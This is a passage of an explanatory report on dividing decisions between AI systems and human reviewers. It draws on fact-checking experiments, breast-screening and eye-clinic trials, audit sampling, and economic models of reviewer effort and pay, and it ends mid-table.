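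A more elaborate design, a statistical model that combined participants' own probabilities with GPT-4o's, reached 75.3% accuracy, hardly better than the simple division. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the software exaggerated its confidence to make people pay more attention. Accuracy would be 74.7% if people believed the inflated numbers, but 73.3% once they learned to discount them, slightly worse than without the exaggeration.

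### The same rule with a 2026 model

V describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could keep their first-stage estimate of it and swap in a newer AI's probabilities. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and a random sample of 5,000 of the statements.

| Model | Full automation | People decide everything with advice | Best division | Share delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
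| GPT-5.6 Sol without web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, letting people make every decision was slightly better than full automation. With Sol and web search, it would cause 34 more mistakes per 1,000 statements than full automation. The best division between Sol and people would still be better than full automation, but by less than half a percentage point. Delegating 100 statements to people gained about five correct answers with GPT-4o and would gain only two or three with Sol, because most of the statements delegated with Sol are near the edges of the delegation range.

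These figures are calculations that hold human behaviour fixed at its 2024 level, and no participants saw Sol's estimates. People might defer more to a model they know to be good, in which case the 83.0% is too low. But V could also be too high in the middle of the range, because participants could search the web when GPT-4o couldn't, and that was probably much of what they contributed. Sol has already searched, so another search may not settle the statements it is still unsure about. If so, even the small estimated gain from delegating 13.9% of the statements is too high.

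The answer key is also imperfect. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key and found the key wrong or ambiguous on 12. If that proportion held for all of Sol's apparent errors, its true error rate would be nearer 5% than 14%. Although the sample is very small, faults in the key could account for a gain of less than half a point.

### When a review is worth paying for

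The delegation rule treats human work as free. If it isn't, the value of a review has to exceed its price:

value of a review = (V(x) − max(x, 1 − x)) × cost of an error.

At x = 0.57, a person in the experiment was right about 64% of the time and GPT-4o 57%. If an error costs $20, human review is worth 0.07 × $20 = $1.40. Participants took about 45 seconds per statement, which costs 25 cents at $20 an hour, so the review is worth more than it costs. A specialist who charges $10 per review would be worth hiring only if an error cost more than about $143.

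At x = 0.5 the gain is 12 points and the review is worth $2.40, but the value falls to zero at 0.33 and 0.69. Any charge for reviewing therefore narrows the delegation range from both ends. With Sol, the average delegated statement would justify spending only about 50 cents. (The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay as careful as the participants were, which depends partly on how they are paid.)

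Counting right answers also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. At the eye clinic, a missed case costs $900, an unnecessary referral $100 and a reading $10. Suppose the grader correctly identifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones, whatever the software's estimate. To maximise right answers, the software should send the grader every patient whose probability of disease is between 10% and 90%, because its own answer for those patients has less than a 90% chance of being right.

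To minimise cost, the clinic should pass patients to the grader when their probability of being ill is between about 2.4% and 44%. At 5%, sending the patient home costs $45 on average, while using the grader costs $24: $14 from mistakes and $10 for the reading. At 60%, referring the patient automatically costs $40, while the grader's mistakes would cost $58, including $54 from ill patients wrongly sent home, and the reading would add another $10. The clinic should therefore have the grader check many patients who are probably healthy, and automatically refer many of those who are more likely to be ill.

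Accuracy is an even less useful measure when the disease is rare. Breast screening finds cancer in roughly 5 or 6 of every 1,000 women, so software that cleared everybody would be right more than 99% of the time.

### Mammography: one reader, two or none

Some researchers want radiology departments to divide cases between doctors and AI instead of having them work together on each one. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes a commentary by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol. In one of their suggested designs, AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest because he co-founded a radiology AI company, but large breast screening trials have since tested similar ideas.

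In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

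Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the design could not have saved much more than half of the reading. Despite the lighter workload, screening found 29% more cancers, or 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and false positives didn't rise significantly.

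Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

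ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. The data don't establish that. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, which it did. That is still a strong result for a method that removes nearly half the reading.

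The extra detections are harder to interpret. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of these probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years. Many would presumably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, which makes a benefit more plausible but doesn't prove it.

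MASAI also tested less automation than one might infer from its workload figure. A radiologist decided every case, so the software was advisory on the diagnosis. On its own, it decided only whether a second radiologist would review the case. Because radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks, the trial can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of the advice.

A Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further by letting software clear low-risk examinations with no human reader, while two radiologists read the others with AI support. The trial applied this strategy and ordinary double reading in parallel to the same 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower with AI, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000.

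However, the AI strategy also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, so it did not meet the trial's requirement that it be no worse than double reading on recalls. The number of cancers found rose by about the same proportion, so a recall was about as likely as before to lead to a cancer diagnosis. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how a screening programme weighs earlier diagnoses against frightening, unnecessary appointments, as well as on the reading hours it saves.

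### Confidence scores that stay reliable

A rule that uses confidence scores to divide cases between software and people depends on the accuracy of those scores. If the software gives a confidence score of 95% to cases it gets right only 70% of the time, the rule will automate cases that a person should review.

When a language model doesn't provide a usable probability, developers can construct one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They took the majority verdict as the answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the confidence. The model alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of several people on each sentence.

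On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This helped even though the human majority was less accurate than the model overall, because the confidence score identified sentences the model was more likely to get wrong. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new set.

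Jain and colleagues also tested what information to show people judging the delegated sentences. The model's verdict and confidence didn't significantly improve their accuracy, much as Agarwal and colleagues found. Search results and quotations from sources significantly raised individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this evidence and majority voting, the divided system reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of that last gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

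V can therefore change as people learn and as the selection of cases changes. Some earlier methods for dividing work, including the one in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, treat human accuracy on a case as fixed. But people who know that the software has already removed the obvious cases have different expectations about the rest. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy without any estimate implied that they would be right on 61% of the statements that GPT-4o rated as likely to be false. People who saw the coarse estimate were right on 73%. An organisation should measure V under the arrangement it plans to use, and measure it again later.

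A software update can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions on Norwegian mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but assigning two readers to cases scored 10 is then no longer quite the policy that MASAI tested. Even without an update, a new site can require new cut-offs. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 British screening sites, the pattern of cases differed enough from the earlier data that the cut-offs needed recalibration, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

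### Auditing the cases nobody sees

A person may notice when software wrongly sends them a case, but no one checks the cases it wrongly clears. A fact-checking service may never hear about a false statement it approved, and a woman whose mammogram the software cleared may learn of her cancer only when she finds a lump a year later.

Trials can hide this problem because they usually keep people reading everything. For comparison, radiologists in the Spanish trial also read the mammograms that the AI strategy cleared, so they could find cancers there. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* studied software that tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read those. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study in which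 software could have removed about 70% of human reading while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Researchers could calculate the 2.7% only because people had already found those cancers, so a programme that stopped this reading could not check the figure.

It can recover some of that information by sending a random sample of automated cases to people. The Spanish researchers say that screening without a radiologist's review needs extra quality checks, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

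Auditors find few errors in a simple random sample, so it helps to sample more heavily near the cut-off. Suppose software clears 10,000 cases. It is wrong in 5% of the 1,000 nearest the cut-off and in 0.5% of the other 9,000, which makes 95 errors. If auditors check 500 cases at random, they can expect to find about five errors. If they check 250 from each group, they can expect to find about 14. To estimate the total, they count each error near the cut-off as 4 errors and each error in the other group as 36, because each checked case represents that many cases in its group.

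The audit sample should include cases far from the cut-off as well as near it. The most dangerous failure is when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence about something new, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner, and those cases may lie far from any cut-off. Auditors may go along with the software if they know it has cleared a case, so the sample should be mixed unmarked into their normal work.

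Even a careful audit finds only mistakes that a person can see. Cancers that both the software and the auditor miss appear later in hospital records, and the MASAI trial had to follow each woman for two years to count them. Audits give early warning, but a screening programme also needs follow-up to get a fuller count.

Audits also let an organisation check the software's probabilities at the extremes, where the software decides alone. The cases delegated to people only provide evidence about probabilities in the middle of the range. With the outcomes of audited cases, the organisation can check, for example, whether the software is still right 98% of the time when it reports 98% confidence.

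## What it costs to keep a human reviewer attentive

Audits can count the mistakes that reviewers let through, but they don't give reviewers a reason to look harder. People who work with a machine that is usually right are prone to automation bias. Sometimes they follow wrong advice, as when a doctor accepts the machine's finding of "no fracture" although the X-ray shows one. They can also miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a pharmacist stops checking for dangerous drug combinations unless an alert appears.

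*The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers' ratings were correct 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. This gap overstates how much a wrong suggestion hurts accuracy compared with working alone, because some of the 79.7% presumably came from copying the AI. Still, readers who correct so few of the AI's errors aren't much of a safeguard.

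Automation bias can coexist with the automation neglect found among the radiologists who read X-rays with AI. A reviewer may accept most recommendations without checking them, and trust their own opinion too much on the few they examine.

### Why a better machine gets less scrutiny

Inattention can be perfectly rational. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work the case out alone. Working it out takes effort, which costs the person λ. Let D be the difference to the person between a right and a wrong final answer. Someone who looks after their own interests accepts the AI's answer whenever

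P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − λ/D.

Suppose avoiding the effort is worth 50 cents to the person, and a right answer earns them $5 more than a wrong one. Then λ/D is 10 percentage points. A person who would be right 80% of the time accepts any recommendation with at least a 70% chance of being right, even though the employer would prefer them to do the work. Explaining the AI's reliability again won't help, because they already know exactly how reliable it is.

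Improving the AI can make the final decisions worse, because the person may stop checking its work. Suppose that checking always reveals the right answer, and that the effort of checking offsets a tenth of what a right decision is worth to the person. They check an AI that is wrong 15% of the time, so all the final decisions are correct. If a new version is wrong only 8% of the time, they stop checking, and 8% of the final decisions are wrong. The final decisions return to their earlier accuracy only as the AI gets close to perfect.

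### The recruiters who fell asleep, or didn't

This argument comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which also describes an early and much-cited test of it. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew how good each was at mathematics. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

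Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it on eight résumés. The results come from the last 32 résumés and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI assistance | Time per résumé | Correct decisions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 seconds | 72% | – |
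| 75% accurate | 30 seconds | 75% | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 19 seconds | 74% | 85% |
| Always right | 19 seconds | 85% | 100% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent almost 40% less time on each résumé than those with the weaker one. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the gap arose because the weaker AI slowed people down. The number of sections recruiters opened in each résumé hardly differed.

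The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The 1-point difference between the two imperfect AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the weaker AI led to better assessments rests on a 10-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference on that scale is borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the controls).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had always followed it. Their decisions lowered the score to 74%, so on average they overruled it too much. Even recruiters who had read that their AI was right more than 99% of the time went against it in about 15% of cases, which is hard to describe as inattention.

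Collins also notes that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". They may have reacted to the wording. Collins expects the effect on time to replicate but not the effect on accuracy, which seems about right.

### Who decides affects how hard people work

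An employer can also influence effort by choosing who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority to this choice.

Suppose a manager and an AI are looking for someone to hire. One candidate is best for the employer, and the manager would most enjoy working with another. Hiring the employer's favourite is worth B to the employer and βb to the manager. Hiring the manager's favourite is worth αB to the employer and b to the manager. Both α and β are at most 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer. Hiring nobody is worth zero, and most other candidates are so bad that nobody would pick a candidate blindly.

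The AI identifies the employer's favourite with probability E, at no extra cost. The manager chooses an effort level e, which is also the probability of learning what each candidate is worth. Whoever has authority acts on their own answer if they have one, and otherwise accepts the other's. The employer's average payoff is therefore

- if the manager decides: eαB + (1 − e)EB
- if the AI decides: EB + (1 − E)eαB.

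In this example, α = 0.8, β = 0.5, B = b = 1, and effort e reduces the manager's payoff by e²/2. A manager who decides gets 1 if they find their favourite option and an average of 0.5E from the AI's choice if they find nothing, so their optimal effort is e = 1 − 0.5E. If the AI decides, the manager's work matters only when the AI fails, so their optimal effort is e = 1 − E.

| AI finds the answer | Effort if manager decides | Employer's payoff | Effort if AI decides | Employer's payoff |
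|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 40% of the time | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.60 | 0.688 |
| 70% | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.10 | 0.908 |

With no AI, the employer gets 0.80. An AI that succeeds 40% of the time lowers this to 0.72 at best, even though it is free and never gives bad advice. The loss comes entirely from the manager's reduced effort. If the manager kept working at full effort and the AI had authority, the employer would get 0.88.

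The employer should leave the decision to the manager until the AI succeeds two thirds of the time, and should then give the AI authority. But the employer does better than with no AI only above 75%. If the best system on sale succeeds 70% of the time, this employer should do without it. (The working paper also offers a simplified condition for these effort costs, under which the AI should always decide. It doesn't follow from the payoff equations, which the figures here use.)

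Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI by who should have authority and whether the employer would want the AI to be better or worse.

| | Employer wants a better AI | Employer wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Person decides | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

In the example, an AI that succeeds more than two thirds of the time is a replacement AI. One that succeeds between 40% and two thirds of the time is an augmentation AI, because the manager decides and each improvement in the AI helps the employer.

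Below 40%, improvements hurt the employer because they reduce the manager's effort too much. The employer might then prefer an antagonistic AI, whose suggestions the manager dislikes enough to work harder. Suppose half of the 40% AI's suggestions are candidates worth 0.8 to the employer and nothing to the manager. The manager's effort then rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and the employer's payoff rises from 0.72 to about 0.76, which is still less than the employer would get with no AI.

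With an unreliable AI, the employer gives the AI authority but keeps it weaker than it could be so that people stay alert for its failures. This arrangement doesn't occur with these numbers, but it could if the manager liked the AI's choices much more, because giving the manager authority would then do little to increase effort.

The example is unfavorable to AI because a manager working alone always finds the answer. If b is 0.5 instead of 1, a manager working alone cares less about the outcome and finds the answer only half the time. The same 40% AI then raises the employer's payoff from 0.40 to 0.56. A weak AI is therefore most likely to do harm where people were already doing the job well. With these effort costs, the employer also never gains from partly weakening an AI, because either using the best available system or using none is always at least as good.

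### The price of a careful check

In the hiring example, the manager's reward for effort was getting their own choice. Most reviewers have no such stake in the outcome, so an employer has to motivate them another way, perhaps by paying for correct results.

Suppose an AI is wrong with probability p, and checking a case costs the reviewer $1 of effort and reveals every error. The employer can't see whether the reviewer checked, but pays a bonus R whenever the final output is correct. A reviewer who checks earns R − 1. One who approves the output without looking earns R(1 − p) on average. Checking is worthwhile only if

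R − 1 ≥ R(1 − p), which is to say R ≥ 1/p.

The bonus must be at least $10 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and at least $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer pays it on every correct case, including those where the AI was already right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

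If a $1 check has probability p of preventing an error, it prevents expected damage of p times the error's cost. The check is therefore worthwhile for everyone involved, taken together, if an error costs more than $1/p. But the employer has to pay a bonus of $1/p to get the check done, so paying is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $1/p².

| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus per correct case | Checking is worth $1 if an error costs over | Employer gains from paying if an error costs over |
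|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

With an error rate of 1% and errors that cost $2,000 each, each check would prevent an average of $20 of damage for $1 of effort, but a self-interested employer still wouldn't pay for it. Wharton suggests that such an employer may delay adopting the AI, use it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

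AI can also make it harder to motivate workers whose job isn't to check its answers. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, study investment projects in which AI and people do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so the employer has to pay more to make effort worthwhile. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a similar result by Lu and Tomlin, in which giving managers a machine's sales forecast can reduce the effort they put into their own.

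Checking only a random sample of the output doesn't solve the problem. If the employer inspects one case in ten and pays bonuses only on those, each bonus must be ten times as large. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that pay proportional to the number of correct cases must grow at least as fast as 1/p as errors become rarer. Under the more elaborate rules it covers, including rewards for agreeing with other reviewers, the required pay still grows without limit, though possibly much more slowly.

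Rewarding reviewers for large batches can greatly reduce the cost of keeping them attentive. Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 cases with an AI that is wrong 0.1% of the time, and gets a single bonus only if every output is correct. A reviewer who checks nothing still has a 37% chance of getting it. A bonus of about $1,582, or $1.58 per case, is enough to make checking all 1,000 worthwhile. But the employer has to find out about every mistake. That may be feasible for misdirected parcels, because recipients complain, but a missed cancer can take two years to be discovered.

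The paradox also depends on the employer being unable to take money away. A $1,000 penalty for each error gives the same incentive as a $1,000 bonus for each correct case, and a reviewer who checks everything never pays it. However, few employees would accept a job with such penalties, and real reviewers miss some errors even when they try. (Legal liability can act as a penalty too.)

### Paying for attention where it matters

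Employers can reduce the cost by making checks easier. If highlighting the relevant line of a document cuts the value of the effort in each check from $1 to 10 cents, the necessary bonus also falls by 90%. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making checks easier and teaching people to recognise which tasks the AI handles reliably.

It helps even more if the AI's errors are predictable. Suppose the AI is wrong in 0.1% of cases overall, but 90% of its errors fall in an identifiable 1% of cases. The error rate in that group is 9%, so a bonus of about $11 is enough for those cases. Averaged over all cases, the bonus costs 11 cents per case instead of $1,000. The employer automates the other 99% and accepts about one error in 10,000 of them. Sorting by confidence also worked for the fact-checkers, but here its purpose is to lower the cost of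 keeping the reviewer attentive.

Holstein and colleagues tested three pay schemes on 180 people who classified distorted photographs with AI advice. The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, whether they accepted the AI's answer or worked it out themselves. A second group earned 3 pence for each correct answer and another 3 pence if they had worked it out alone. A third group also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence if they had worked it out alone, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

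The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the final answers. The flat bonus led some participants to work alone just to collect the money, even when this didn't improve the result. An employer who pays reviewers for every override should expect some to override just for the money, too.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for attention in a way that doesn't depend on how often the AI fails. The employer makes the AI give wrong answers in a small, random share of cases whose right answers are already known. Reviewers know the share but not which cases it includes, and they earn a bonus for each of these errors they correct.

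If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus for catching one is $20, checking a case earns the reviewer an extra 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which covers the $1 of effort. The employer pays about $1 per case whether the AI is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%.

The AI must be forced to err on the test questions. Many online labour platforms already mix in questions with known answers, but if the AI answers them normally, a reviewer who copies it will pass nearly all of them. Airport security comes closer to the proposal by inserting fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays.

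Besides the bonus, the employer pays for someone to make each planted case and for the time reviewers spend on it. If a convincing medical case costs $30 to prepare, planting them at a 5% rate adds $1.50 per case, more than the bonuses. The employer could instead plant errors in 1% of cases and raise the bonus to $100, which cuts the preparation cost to 30 cents per case and keeps the average incentive the same. But a reviewer who handles 200 cases a month would then have a 13% chance of seeing no planted errors that month, and people who dislike uncertain pay may put in less effort.

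The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are obvious, reviewers will learn to glance at each case for obvious mistakes and will still miss the subtle ones. Realistic errors are hard to make when the AI rarely fails, because the employer has few real failures to imitate. As in the test for token review, the employer also has to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

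In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer either finds an error or accepts the AI's answer. In a yes-or-no task, a reviewer could also reverse every recommendation without looking at the case, which would earn every bonus but get most of the real cases wrong. The employer therefore also needs cases in which the AI is known to be right, and must reduce the pay of reviewers who reverse those.

Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works on real reviewers. Yin and colleagues applied it to data from an opinion survey and a study of proteins, and calculated that it would cut the cost of an equally precise estimate by roughly 70% to 80%. But they assumed how workers would respond to the payments, and some of the saving came from choosing more carefully which cases to send to people.

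Planted errors might also keep reviewers in practice. In a model in *The Institutional Window*, people gain skill by handling the AI's failures and lose it when they leave the work to the machine. To keep their skill from declining, they must stay actively engaged in at least this share of cases:

γ/(φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φπ equals γ, they must engage in half of the cases. If the AI then becomes ten times as reliable, the share rises to 91%. For radiology, the paper puts it above nine in ten.

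The result is less severe if people also learn from checking correct answers. It disappears if they learn as much from correct answers as from failures, which seems unlikely but conceivable for a trainee. Planting errors shows people more failures without making the AI worse, though only realistic errors would teach them much.

### How much effort people actually withdraw

Real people are less calculating than the people in these models, who work only as hard as their incentives justify. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, seeing GPT-4o's estimate reduced effort by only about a tenth. Participants who saw it said they had used outside sources for 63% of statements, rather than 69%, and clicked the search link for 37%, rather than 42%.

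Participants put in less effort mainly when GPT-4o was confident. When it put the chance that a statement was true above 75%, showing participants the estimate cut the time they spent by 7 seconds. When the estimate was between 25% and 75%, showing it cut the time by about 1 second, which could be due to chance. Saving effort where the AI is probably right is sensible, and it did little damage. The researchers estimate that the information participants gathered themselves was almost as accurate as without advice, except on statements that GPT-4o rated as probably false, where its accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. Showing people the exact estimate was still the best policy for the statements they had to judge, but Dell'Acqua describes situations in which a less informative AI does better, as do Athey and colleagues.

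The payments alone can't explain why participants worked so hard. When GPT-4o gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, checking raised participants' chance of being right by 12 percentage points. That was worth about 4 cents in bonuses for most of a minute's work, not counting a small chance of winning $20. When GPT-4o gave a 100% chance, they would have earned more by copying its answer, but they still spent about 60% as long as they did at 50%. Some may have enjoyed the task or felt obliged to do it properly. Many also overestimated their own judgment, which makes checking seem more worthwhile than it is. Similarly, in Dell'Acqua's model, people who underrate the AI make better decisions because they keep checking.

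The professional radiologists and recruiters didn't simply stop paying attention either, since neither group spent noticeably less time on a case with AI than without it.

These experiments are reassuring about systems that fail fairly often. GPT-4o was wrong about 27% of the statements, and the better recruiting AI was wrong about 15% of the résumés, so anyone who kept checking would soon find a mistake. The fact-checkers also learned the right answer after every statement, and most finished in under an hour. But a reviewer who reads 50 cases a day from a system with a 0.1% error rate will encounter a mistake only about once a month, and may not hear about the ones they miss.

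## What the human step does to output, costs and wages

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can read only a limited number of cases in a day. When cases are waiting for review, that limit determines how much the whole system produces, however fast the software is.

### One specialist, four arrangements

Suppose a specialist takes 10 minutes per case and finishes 6 an hour. If advice from software cuts this to 8 minutes, output rises to 7.5 cases an hour. If the software instead decides the easier half of the cases alone, and the harder half take the specialist 12 minutes each, the specialist finishes 5 hard cases an hour while the software handles 5 easy ones, for a total of 10. Under full automation, the specialist no longer limits output.

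All four results come from one formula:

cases finished per specialist hour = 60 / (s × m),

where s is the share of cases that reach the specialist and m is the minutes each of those takes. The table adds the cost of the specialist's time at $120 an hour.

| Arrangement | Share reaching the specialist | Minutes each | Cases per hour | Specialist's cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 100% | 10 | 6 | $20 |
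| Software advises | 100% | 8 | 7.5 | $16 |
| Software decides half | 50% | 12 | 10 | $12 |
| Software decides all | 0% | – | No limit from the specialist | $0 |

Advice can raise output only by reducing m, and it would have to save 40% of the specialist's time to reach 10 cases an hour. Even a 20% saving looks optimistic. The radiologists who read X-rays with AI took about 4% longer per patient, which here would mean 5.8 cases an hour, and visits at Penda's clinics took as long with AI Consult as without it.

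Automating half the cases doesn't double output, because the software handles the quick ones. If the hard cases slowed to 16 minutes each, perhaps because the specialist no longer had easy ones as a break, total output would fall back to 7.5 cases an hour.

With full automation, the limit becomes how quickly the clinic can photograph patients' eyes. If one operator with one camera needs 10 minutes per patient, the clinic is back to 6 patients an hour until it buys another camera. But an operator costs much less than a specialist and is easier to train.

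### A trial in an overcrowded eye clinic

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) tested this at a hospital retina clinic in Rangpur, Bangladesh. The clinic had three specialists, took no appointments and had far more patients than it could see. The researchers used LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye exam that American regulators authorized in 2018, and randomized 105 clinic days between March and July 2022.

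All 993 participants had the AI exam. Of the 494 who came on the 51 AI days, those whose result showed no referable disease went home, and the others saw a specialist. On the 54 control days, all 499 participants saw a specialist regardless of their AI result. The specialists didn't know which kind of day it was.

On AI days, 331 of the 494 participants (67%) needed no specialist. The clinic completed 1.59 visits by people with diabetes per specialist hour on those days, 40% more than the 1.14 on control days. Counting patients without diabetes as well, the increase was 21%.

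The specialists worked at the same pace on AI days and control days. They saw 1.12 people with diabetes an hour on both, with 858 in 763 hours on AI days and 920 in 819 hours on control days. (These totals include many people who weren't eligible for the AI exam.) The whole gain in output came from the 331 people the software handled, who made up 28% of the patients with diabetes on AI days. If specialists see only the other 72% at an unchanged pace, output should rise by 39% (1/0.72 ≈ 1.39), which is almost exactly what happened.

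The 40% productivity gain counts only specialists' hours, not the time operators spent photographing patients' eyes. At about 10 minutes per exam, photographing 494 people took some 82 hours. Specialists spent an average of 17 minutes on each patient, so the 331 patients who didn't see one would have taken up to 94 hours of specialists' time, and probably less, since healthy eyes are quicker to examine. The clinic used roughly one hour of an operator's time for each specialist hour it saved, which is a good exchange where specialists are scarce.

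The software had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0% when judged against a human grader. Those figures imply that about five or six of the 331 people sent home had disease, and that about 60 of the 140 people the software flagged did not. Each false alarm took a specialist's time, so a model with fewer false alarms would have raised output further.

Despite the extra visits, the clinic didn't schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease on AI days. It scheduled 0.61 per AI day and 0.70 per control day, a difference that chance could easily explain. Abramoff and colleagues also report that productivity rose 2.65-fold after adjustment for patient complexity, but I'm wary of that number.

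It weights output by disease severity, and sending healthy people home raises the average severity of those who remain even if the specialists do nothing differently.

Patients were always waiting in this setting, so each freed slot filled immediately. In a clinic with appointments, output rises only if schedulers add slots, and a clinic without a queue would gain idle time instead.

The trial's lead author also has a large financial stake in the result. Abràmoff (2024) discloses in *The Intersection of Health and Innovation* that he is a founder, investor, director and consultant of Digital Diagnostics, which makes the software, and that he holds patents. Preregistration, randomization and the concealment of AI days limit how far this stake could have affected the main result, and the arithmetic is easy to check. A repeat in more than one hospital by researchers with no financial stake would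 still be useful.

### Why the last few points of accuracy can cost too much

The Bangladeshi clinic used software that somebody else had already paid to develop. A firm that has to pay for accuracy itself faces the rising costs that Li and colleagues describe. Simplified, their cost equation is

total cost = (1 − δr) × wage bill without AI + cost of the AI.

Here δ is the share of the work that the technology could do, and r is the share of that portion that the AI actually takes over. Raising r requires a more accurate model, and each extra point of accuracy saves roughly the same amount in wages but costs more than the last.

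Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on a task and AI could do 80% of it. The AI costs below are invented, but they rise in the way the model assumes. The last two columns split the cost of the AI equally among firms that share one system, and exclude the cost of running it.

| Share of the automatable work AI takes over | Cost of the AI | Remaining wages | Total, one firm | Total, 10 firms share | Total, 100 firms share |
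|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $61,000 | $60,100 |
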